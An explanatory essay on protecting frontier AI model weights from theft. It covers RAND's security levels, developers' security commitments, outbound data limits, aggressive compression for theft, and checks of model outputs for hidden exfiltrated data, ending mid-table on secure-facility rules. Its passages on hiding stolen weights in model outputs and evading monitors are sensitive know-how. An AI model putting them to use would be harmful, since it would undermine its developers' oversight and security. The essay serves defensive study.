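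The number of people involved is probably the easiest difference to reduce. Thirteen people can take part in a ceremony without any of them seeing the key. RAND's proposal that staff use weights through restricted interfaces follows the same principle. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings as tasks that need direct access to weights, but the computers need that access, while the people running the experiments mostly need the results.

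### What happens after a theft

A signing key is valuable only while other people's computers accept it. If a thief took the root key, IANA would aim to publish an interim replacement within 48 hours, according to its *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). It would give network operators at least 30 days' notice before relying on the new key alone, then revoke the old one. The thief might do a lot of harm in that month, but afterwards the stolen key would be useless on any system that had switched to the new one.

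Planned replacement is much slower, because computers all over the world have to trust a new key before the old one can be retired. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the current root key appeared in January 2025 and took over signing on 11 October 2026, and IANA plans to revoke its predecessor in January 2027. ICANN reported in July 2026 that more than 95% of the systems that send it data trusted the new key.

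Stolen weights run on any suitable hardware, whatever the developer announces, because they don't depend on anyone's trust as a signing key does. They are more like the contents of an encrypted file. If a thief has copied the file and later gets its key, changing the key doesn't help the owner, because the thief can already read his copy.

Keys can also be discarded with little loss. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it unused, because it was changing HSMs and needed another key. If couriers lose track of a backup while distributing a new key, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it. A developer that had spent $200 million training a model could hardly discard it because of a broken seal.

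Tamper evidence is therefore less useful for weights. An owner who finds a broken seal on an HSM can replace the key, perhaps before the thief has used it, but a developer who finds one on a server that was running a model may learn only that the weights have been stolen. Tamper evidence is more useful on new hardware, which the developer can reject before loading any weights.

### What AI companies can borrow

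The most direct use of an HSM is to guard the keys that encrypt stored weights, and a company could require several people to release those keys. This doesn't protect the decrypted copy of the weights in a running server's memory. For data moving between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices rated at least Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, and use two in series from different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

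A developer can also use two-person control for rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting weights or changing who has access to them, but not for every answer a model gives. It can still control the code that handles the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting that code run only after someone has tested and signed it. The developer could then protect the signing key much as IANA protects its own.

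A full ceremony for each release would be expensive, though perhaps not prohibitively so. Thirteen people for four and a half hours is 58.5 hours of work. Doing this 250 working days a year would take about 14,600 hours, or seven to eight full-time employees. A large AI company could afford the wages. The delay would probably be the bigger problem, since researchers want to change their code many times a day, and a company racing its rivals would be tempted to shorten the checks.

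Some of IANA's simpler rules would cost an AI company very little. For example, its *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires staff to treat any loss of contact with the alarm monitoring system as an intrusion. This is a sensible precaution against a combined attack, because if a hacker cut the connection to help a burglar, staff would respond as if they had detected a break-in.

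Their large size gives weights one clear advantage over keys. Two terabytes of weights is nearly eight billion times the size of the 256-byte root key. A limit on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of weights, but it could not stop a key from leaking, since a key would fit in one short message. RAND expects frontier models to grow substantially, which would help further, although a thief may be able to compress the file. Size mainly hinders theft over a network, so a hacker blocked there would have good reason to look for an insider with a portable drive.

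## The five security levels and where AI developers stand

Each of RAND's five security levels has an aim and a benchmark. A system meets the aim of SL3, for example, if it can probably stop the attackers in OC3. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND thinks such a system needs at a minimum. Saying that a company is "at SL3" could therefore mean that criminals and insiders would probably fail to steal its weights, or that the company has put the listed measures in place.

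A company might carry out every measure in a benchmark and still lose its weights because an engineer left an extra copy on a poorly protected server. Another might skip several measures but achieve the benchmark's aim by stopping the same attackers in other ways. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need correction. It suggests using them to distinguish companies that consistently fall short of what experts expect from those that reach similar goals in a slightly different way.

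RAND leaned towards a fixed list of measures, rather than publishing the aims alone, because the security of AI companies also matters to people outside them. General frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, increasingly leave each organisation to define its own security needs. That suits a firm whose failures hurt mainly itself, but a company can follow flexible guidance and remain insecure. Staff working through a fixed list, however, may neglect a weakness specific to their own system.

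The link between each list and its aim rests on expert judgement. RAND revised the benchmarks in response to experts' comments but did not test them against attackers. A company's use of the SL3 measures is therefore some evidence that criminals would fail to steal its weights, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much one trusts the experts.

### From SL1 to SL5

Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

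A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs and more skilled hackers who attack at random. A company gets much of this protection just by using modern devices and cloud providers. RAND advises companies at this level to rely on existing security products, because in-house ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. To meet the SL1 benchmark, a company only has to encrypt the weights on a "best effort" basis.

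SL2 is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. It differs from SL1 mainly in that the company applies well-known good practice everywhere. One measure is to keep the weights only on servers, never on local devices. Thiergart said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that AI developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops.

SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The company has to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or abilities. For example, the attacker may work there, have a zero-day, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The company reduces the attack surface (everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit) as far as it can. It also has to hire an elite red team to attack the system as an adversary would. RAND says this team should have substantial funding, see the design and the code, and test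 what an insider could do.

A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state institutions. For its most critical protections, the company relies on specialised hardware instead of software and general-purpose hardware, which may change how it sets up its data centres. Under the benchmark, the company should also vet its investors, put preventing leaks ahead of other goals, and give its security team the power to refuse compromises that other departments want.

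RAND words the aim of SL5 more cautiously than those of the lower levels, where systems "can likely thwart" their attackers. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Security takes priority over uptime, so staff may not plug an outside device into that network even to fix a critical fault. RAND also asks for protection equivalent to that of the most tightly held Top Secret material.

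SL4 and SL5 are defined by defeating most of the operations they cover, not all, so a company could meet either standard and still have its weights stolen. Suppose an SL4 system has a 90% chance of defeating each standard state operation, and ten such operations target it over several years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

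### Two newer sets of controls

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 adds about 40 measures to the 66 or so in the two levels below. Some are specific, such as a named technical standard for logging in to the network. Others, such as "general increased capacity" for the security team, leave a lot to interpretation.

The SL3 framework that RAND published in August 2026 is more detailed, with 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53. The larger number probably reflects a finer division of the work more than a more ambitious goal, since the framework is still meant to defend against organised crime and insiders. RAND intends companies to introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months. A company that started from scratch on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027, and one that already had many of the controls should be faster. RAND doesn't treat SL3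 as a research problem, so if its estimate is right, a large developer that is still below SL3 in late 2027 will be mostly responsible for the delay.

The task force behind the SL5 draft began work in March 2025 and has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank the chief information security officer of OpenAI, a former holder of that post at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. They add that being thanked does not imply endorsement of the whole text.

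The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and buying suitable hardware. Chipmakers need years to add a security feature, so a developer that wants one has to ask while the chip is still being designed.

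NIST wrote many of its controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft reprints a control, fills in some of the blanks, leaves the rest to the company and adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organisation to enforce its own rules about where information may travel. The draft supplies the rule that all data from outside must stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening for content that could corrupt or manipulate an AI model.

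The draft also changes what SL5 covers. RAND's levels concern only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent sabotage and to protect research know-how and the models' inputs and outputs. A company could therefore reach SL5 as RAND defines it without meeting the draft's requirements. But the draft's strictest protections apply to "covered models", and each company sets the capability threshold at which a model counts as covered. A company that sets a very high threshold could comply without applying those protections to its best model.

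To reach SL5, a company that fully followed version 0.1 would also need to meet most of the existing high-security baselines. Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions with large consequences: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in incoming data, and whether long-distance connections between sites can withstand attack by a state. They say the best available screening of incoming data is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

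### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. A model's ASL depends on how dangerous the model might be and determines which safeguards it requires. ASL-3 includes a security standard to protect the weights and a deployment standard to limit misuse by customers.

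Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule this out, so it adopted them as a precaution. In its report on the decision, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting the weights from non-state attackers.

ASL-3 is similar to SL3, but Anthropic also leaves out some insiders. Its August 2026 risk report treated sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. RAND's SL3 has no exception for sophisticated insiders. It does exclude an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because he would be part of a state operation. But it covers a skilled engineer who steals the weights for his own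 reasons, and Anthropic may well count him as sophisticated. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still be below SL3.

How much this exception matters depends on who counts as sophisticated. If the term means only people trained like spies, few employees qualify. If it includes anyone who already works on the machines that hold the weights, the standard excludes the people best placed to steal them, and might even exclude administrators at the cloud companies that own some of those machines.

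Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls it the most significant update so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI mentions a RAND security level among the safeguards this argument affects.

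Anthropic has a reasonable case. It pointed out that RAND considers robust protection against states "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from the national security community. A company that promises to reach such a level alone, or else stop, will probably either break the promise or stop while its rivals continue. But the promise to pause made the old security targets binding. If every developer promises its best security only if the others do the same, each can wait for someone else to go first.

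Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, reflects the change. The main text covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix. So outsiders have to learn about Anthropic's security largely from what it chooses to disclose in the risk reports.

Faisal writes that Anthropic's August report judged the company's security not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and said that no frontier developer met the bar. Claude Opus 4 was already more than a year old. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic also revealed in the 186-page report that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The security judgment would apply to that model too, and a thief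 could steal it before its release.

An essay from IFP, an American think tank, makes the commitments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind look weaker. Its writers helped create RAND's levels and were arguing for a large government programme, so they had some reason to stress the gaps. They say that DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. They also say that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay seems to date from 2025, and the companies may have strengthened their frameworks since.

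### Outside estimates

A company's actual security may be better or worse than its promises. Companies don't publish their security levels, but in her May 2025 talk Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that others were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. It also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover the risks from outside contractors.

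Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, published in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, relied on two people familiar with the matter to place both companies at or just below SL3. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and the government should require it.

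Daily Sabah reports that neither company commented immediately when Reuters asked. According to Gupta, Anthropic says that it has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needs continued cooperation between companies and governments. Faisal, who summarised the story for a Pakistani technology site, writes that Anthropic disputed how the assessments were characterised because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

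If that is right, the objection has some merit. An outsider can't easily see whether a company sweeps its data centres for hidden devices or how many employees can read the weights, so an outside rating is closer to an informed opinion about the aim than to a check against 262 controls. The rating could be too low or too high, because the reviewers might have missed good defences that the company keeps secret or serious gaps that it doesn't know about.

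The estimates agree quite well, but they may not be independent, because few people study this subject and several of the estimates could draw on the same conversations. Anthropic's own report is stronger evidence about the threat from states, because a company has little reason to understate its security. It is much less clear whether the two companies are slightly above or slightly below SL3. The difference would matter most to someone worried about insiders, since a state that wants the weights could steal them in either case.

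The estimates also show that a company's commitments don't reliably predict its security. If IFP's account was right, OpenAI reached roughly SL3 without committing to any level. Companies have their own reasons to keep out criminals, who could extort them or sell their most valuable asset. Those reasons weaken above SL3, where the measures cost much more and much of the benefit goes to other people.

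### Can any system reach SL5?

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting a slightly stricter benchmark and others a slightly looser one. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

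The first view is hard to reconcile with how RAND built the list. SL3 leaves out measures against attacks that only states can mount, such as getting a trained agent hired. For SL3 to be enough, its general measures, such as restricting who can access the weights, would have to stop that agent too. They might if the company carried them out extremely well, but the attacker in an OC5 operation can spend up to a billion dollars looking for lapses.

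The pessimists can point to RAND's list of serious breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. These cases show that strong defences sometimes fail, but not how often, because failed attacks rarely become public. The victims also had far more to defend than a single set of model weights on a purpose-built network.

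Security could be very valuable even if it can't stop a determined state. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations. A company that defeats standard operations forces a state to use one of these and give up another target. Thiergart argues similarly for SL5, saying that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive. This position seems the most plausible to me, but it supports SL4 at least as strongly as SL5.

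RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its list of SL5 measures excluded any that would need novel research, but many of those included still needed development. RAND also doubted that a company could carry them all out without help from the national security community. Rosen likewise told the Financial Times that the companies would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

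IFP suggests the government might help by first studying whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then building small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

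It is also unclear whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. Thiergart calls this an open question, and RAND says it needs more research and development. SL5 may be practical only for models that a company keeps for its own research.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, says that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems automate AI research. The draft gives automated AI research as a main reason for having SL5 and notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force meets its target of 2028 or 2029, the models it most wants to protect could exist before SL5 does.

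### The cost in research speed

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND thinks its proposed restricted interfaces could considerably ease the conflict between security and these priorities.

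Under the SL5 draft, a researcher working in the weight enclave, the isolated set of machines that holds the weights, could not type a line of code, see what the model does and try another, because all code there must first be tested and signed. To limit the disruption to research, Thiergart and colleagues allow faster experiments with less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the secure network, on confined machines without direct access to the weights.

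Strict security would also conflict with the way AI companies hire and work. Thiergart argues that American security clearances take too long for the industry, and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens and would be impossible to replace. She thinks that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for research know-how to require similar sacrifices, possibly including limits on remote work and travel.

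Rosen also warned that stronger security would slow development and have a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. She and the others give no figure for the slowdown, so it is hard to judge whether the companies' reluctance is justified.

An invented example shows why the size of the slowdown matters. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and SL5 would slow its research by 20%. Over a year it would make 9.6 months' worth of progress, so its lead would shrink by 2.4 months. Suppose also that without SL5 there is a 30% chance each year that the rival steals the weights and the whole lead disappears. The expected loss from theft is then 0.9 months, which is less than the loss from SL5, so a company that cared only about its lead would turn SL5 down.

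The calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do to everyone else. IFP argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. If all the leading developers had to slow down by the same 20%, none would lose ground to the others. This is the best argument for Anthropic's view that some commitments need matching, and for Neuberger's view that the government should impose them. Neither approach would slow a foreign rival that didn't take part.

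The task force proposes preparing for SL5 now and accepting slower research only if and when a company activates it. Secure buildings and better chips are expensive, but researchers can work as before until then. IFP recommends the same approach for the government and argues that having the option to activate SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress.

This is sensible, but someone still has to decide when to switch. The need will be greatest when a company's models are improving fastest, which is also when a slowdown would hurt it most. The switch could then take up to six months, and if a state copied the weights in the meantime, that could not be undone.

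## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

A company that switched to SL5 would have to move its best models onto machines with no route to the internet. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets up two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and uses its protected models. This network has no connection to any outside network. The inner one surrounds the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that has to read them. Staff elsewhere on the SL5 network can send the models requests and get answers, but they can't read the weights.

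An intruder would have to get the weights across both boundaries. Thiergart and colleagues also limit how much data can leave an enclave in a given time, in case someone gets through the inner one.

### Inside a weight enclave

The AI chips in an enclave run only code that the company has tested and signed, so a hacker who takes over a server there can't simply start his own program to copy the weights.

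An attacker may still be able to misuse approved programs. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but lets someone who can call it repeatedly copy the whole file. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Chips could be designed to accept operations only in an approved order, or the company could merge small operations into larger blocks that it checks as a whole. The second approach avoids waiting for chipmakers but could make the company's own software more complicated. It is not yet clear that either approach works for training or for research into a model's inner workings.

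The review would also take a lot of work. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The wider SL5 network can span several sites, including ordinary city offices built to the same physical standard. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. If a state has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the flaws are independent, it has a 1% chance of being able to read the traffic. But the two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, and then the chance could be much closer to 10%.

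### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs to send the weights out over a capped connection is:

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

Sending one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, out of a network at one megabit per second takes about 93 days. If the thief can first compress the weights 16-fold, it takes less than six days.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, because a hacker who controls a machine can change its software settings. RAND suggests cables with limited capacity. Such a limit works even if nobody notices the theft, which makes it especially useful against state attackers.

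The draft does not yet set a number, but RAND offers several. One option at SL3 is to let researchers run any code they like on the weights, as long as the total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, the hardware should hold all network connections together to around 5% per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave an isolated network per month. This table applies the formula to a one-terabyte model:

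| Limit | No compression | 16-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 20 months | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights per year | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

One megabit per second is slow for a home internet connection but adds up to nearly four terabytes a year. A company at SL5 has to meet both the SL5 limit and the SL4 limit, which looks stricter. The 50-gigabyte limit covers all outgoing data, including data on discs and paper, and several people must approve each transfer.

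A limit on each person's outgoing data is much weaker than a limit on the total. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get one gigabyte of output per month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or about five weeks with 16-fold compression.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that slowing a leak to months or years may leave the attacker with a model no longer worth having. Slowing it to days or weeks at least gives the security team time to notice and step in.

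A thief may also not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work decently with only four bits per weight. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one token, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink a model with 16-bit weights by a factor of 16. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than their file size. On that assumption, the 5% limit protects a model for two years.

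### Compressing weights in order to steal them

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a thief could compress a model to steal it. Companies already compress models up to about four-fold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to be fast. A thief only has to get the file out, so he can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with more training on his own machines.

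The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
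| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues say that attackers could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The smaller model's result of 1.15 bits per weight is about 14-fold compression, slightly below that range. The exam also does not measure some of the damage, since on ordinary web text the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original.

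The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, against a billion for the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show that bigger models are harder to compress. Other tests in the paper suggest they are easier to compress. The 100-fold claim rests on one of these tests, in which the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of the compressed model, so this test doesn't show how well it would have worked.

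For a company setting a limit on outgoing data, 16-fold compression seems a reasonable assumption, though the company can't rule out 100-fold. Underestimating compression could let an attacker steal the weights, which is worse than losing some bandwidth by overestimating it.

The paper also tests three defences. The first is to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress, which raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. The second is to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

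They prefer the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training without errors. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Even a perfect watermark helps only after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the stolen copy. It could help trace a copy leaked on the internet, but the owner would probably never get to examine one that a state ran in secret.

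### A busy public service

Thiergart and colleagues state that an outbound limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

Brown and colleagues give figures for testing this assumption. They imagine a service whose 100 million daily users each receive ten pages of text (240,000 bits) a day, for a total of 3 terabytes. Their model has 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes, so the service sends out as much data as the whole model every 29 hours. If each user also gets one image a day, the daily total rises to 153 terabytes. The assumption fails here because any limit that lets the customers' answers through would also let the weights through.

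The thief still has to collect the data. In the scenario, he hides it in answers to 200,000 accounts that he controls, and a tenth of what they receive is stolen data. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 188 days if he compresses the weights 32-fold. With images, it takes 118 days, or less than four days with the same compression.

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. A thief then has a 0.2% chance of going undetected for 6,000 days, but an 83% chance for 188 days. They acknowledge that the real risk of detection might rise with the amount of data the thief takes.

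Judging by these figures, a company can take a fairly cheap precaution by keeping the machines that produce images, speech and video physically apart from those that hold the language model's weights. The language model then needs to send out only text, so the limit on outgoing data from its machines can be far lower.

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing traffic when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, but it did not claim to have reached that point. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to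 detect and respond to attacks.

This approach depends on a person or program noticing the theft. The hard limit in the SL5 draft works even if the theft goes unnoticed, but a company with many millions of customers can't set such a limit low enough to protect the weights.

### Checking outputs for hidden data

If a company can't reduce its outgoing traffic, it can check whether the traffic is what the model should have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Given the same weights, prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should produce nearly the same answer again.

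Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose that a company record every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that don't match. This takes less computation than generating the answers again, because the server already has each full answer and can check all its tokens at once.

Uncompromised machines sometimes produce different outputs too, because they round numbers in slightly different ways. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable choice, and a thief trying to avoid detection has to hide the stolen data in those tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the thief could use less than 0.5% of the output. This would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing one terabyte would take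 over 200 days instead of about a day.

However, they assume the weights cannot be compressed. If the thief can compress them 16-fold, the theft would take 12 or 13 days instead of 200. But 0.5% is an upper bound, and they expect real thieves to manage much less.

The method also relies on conditions that a well-placed attacker might undermine. The checking server and the records must be sound, the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and the weights must have no other way out of the network.

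Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. On four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, they simulated attacks by a thief who doesn't know the seeds. The rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest traffic.

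Their own method first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches and how large these are, then adds up the evidence across answers. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1% however long it runs, as long as the prompts and machines stay similar to those used for the first measurements. It caught the same thief every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

A thief who knows the seeds is harder to catch because he can choose to hide data only where two tokens were almost tied, and honest machines also disagree there. The method always caught him on one model when he hid about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

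Suppose the thief with 200,000 accounts could extract 0.03 bits per token without being noticed. He would receive about 5 megabytes a day and would need nearly 2,000 years to copy the 3.6-terabyte model, or about 120 years with 16-fold compression. If he could somehow collect every answer the service gave, he would need about four years, or three months with compression. Output checking therefore looks like a strong defence against theft through customer accounts, if the results hold for frontier models, which are far larger than those tested.

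It protects small secrets much less well, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. At the same rate, one ordinary account would receive a 256-bit encryption key in less than two days. A company should therefore keep the keys to its stored weights away from the servers that answer customers.

### Do outbound limits work?

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly restrict legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

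The optimists and the critics may partly have had different systems in mind. The optimists have the better case for a model that only staff use. If outgoing data is limited to 5% of the size of a one-terabyte model per year, about 137 megabytes can leave each day, enough to send ten pages of text to each of some 4,600 people. Few AI companies would need to send their staff more text than that. For a popular public service, the critics are right that a limit low enough to protect the weights would also block most of the model's answers.

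The critics also have a point that limits on outgoing data can hinder research. Staff who study a model's inner workings often need to examine large amounts of its internal data, and RAND notes that popular tools for this work give the user full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving such work into the enclave and sending out only the results. The company could also remove the model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave. Or the protected model could plan an experiment and leave the work to less capable models outside the enclave. These ideas seem workable, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they would slow research.

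RAND warns that limiting outgoing data may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. A limit also covers only the connections it is applied to, so it does not stop someone from walking out with a drive.

### Training at more than one site

Training is the hardest use to fit within these rules. When a company trains one model in several data centres, the sites have to keep exchanging updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the model. Under a limit of 5% of the model's size a year, sending a set that large would take 20 years.

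The draft allows larger transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from scored attempts) with couriers carrying updates between sites once a day. Ordinary training combines updates from all the chips at every step, so it would need a very different design to work with one exchange a day. The couriers would also take as much data as the model itself contains out of a guarded building hundreds of times a year. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules.

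They might relax the rules if someone could show that a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. They are asking for evidence on this and for ways to train with physical deliveries.

Without an answer, a company would have to do each protected training run in a single building. A company that now trains across several sites could not construct such a building in the six months the task force allows for a switch to SL5. Unless it already had one, it would have to stop training its best models until the building was ready.

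## Physical protection and secure hardware

A building that holds a weight enclave has to keep out people who would physically steal the weights or tamper with the machines. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on ICD 705, the US directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms for the most sensitive classified intelligence. The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), sets uniform requirements so that agencies can use each other's rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

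Private companies have plenty of experience with secure rooms. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number in the private sector at over ten thousand, including both SCIFs and less strict kinds.

### Walls, doors and alarms

The requirements for a SCIF depend on what happens to the secrets when nobody is in the room. With closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes. With open storage, the material stays out. The requirements also depend on whether the site has "security in depth", which means outer layers of protection that make guards likelier to detect an intruder before he reaches the room. For SCIFs inside the United States, the main combinations are:

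| | Closed storage | Open storage with outer layers | Open storage without outer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested wall | Standard | Standard | Reinforced |
| Guards must respond within | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

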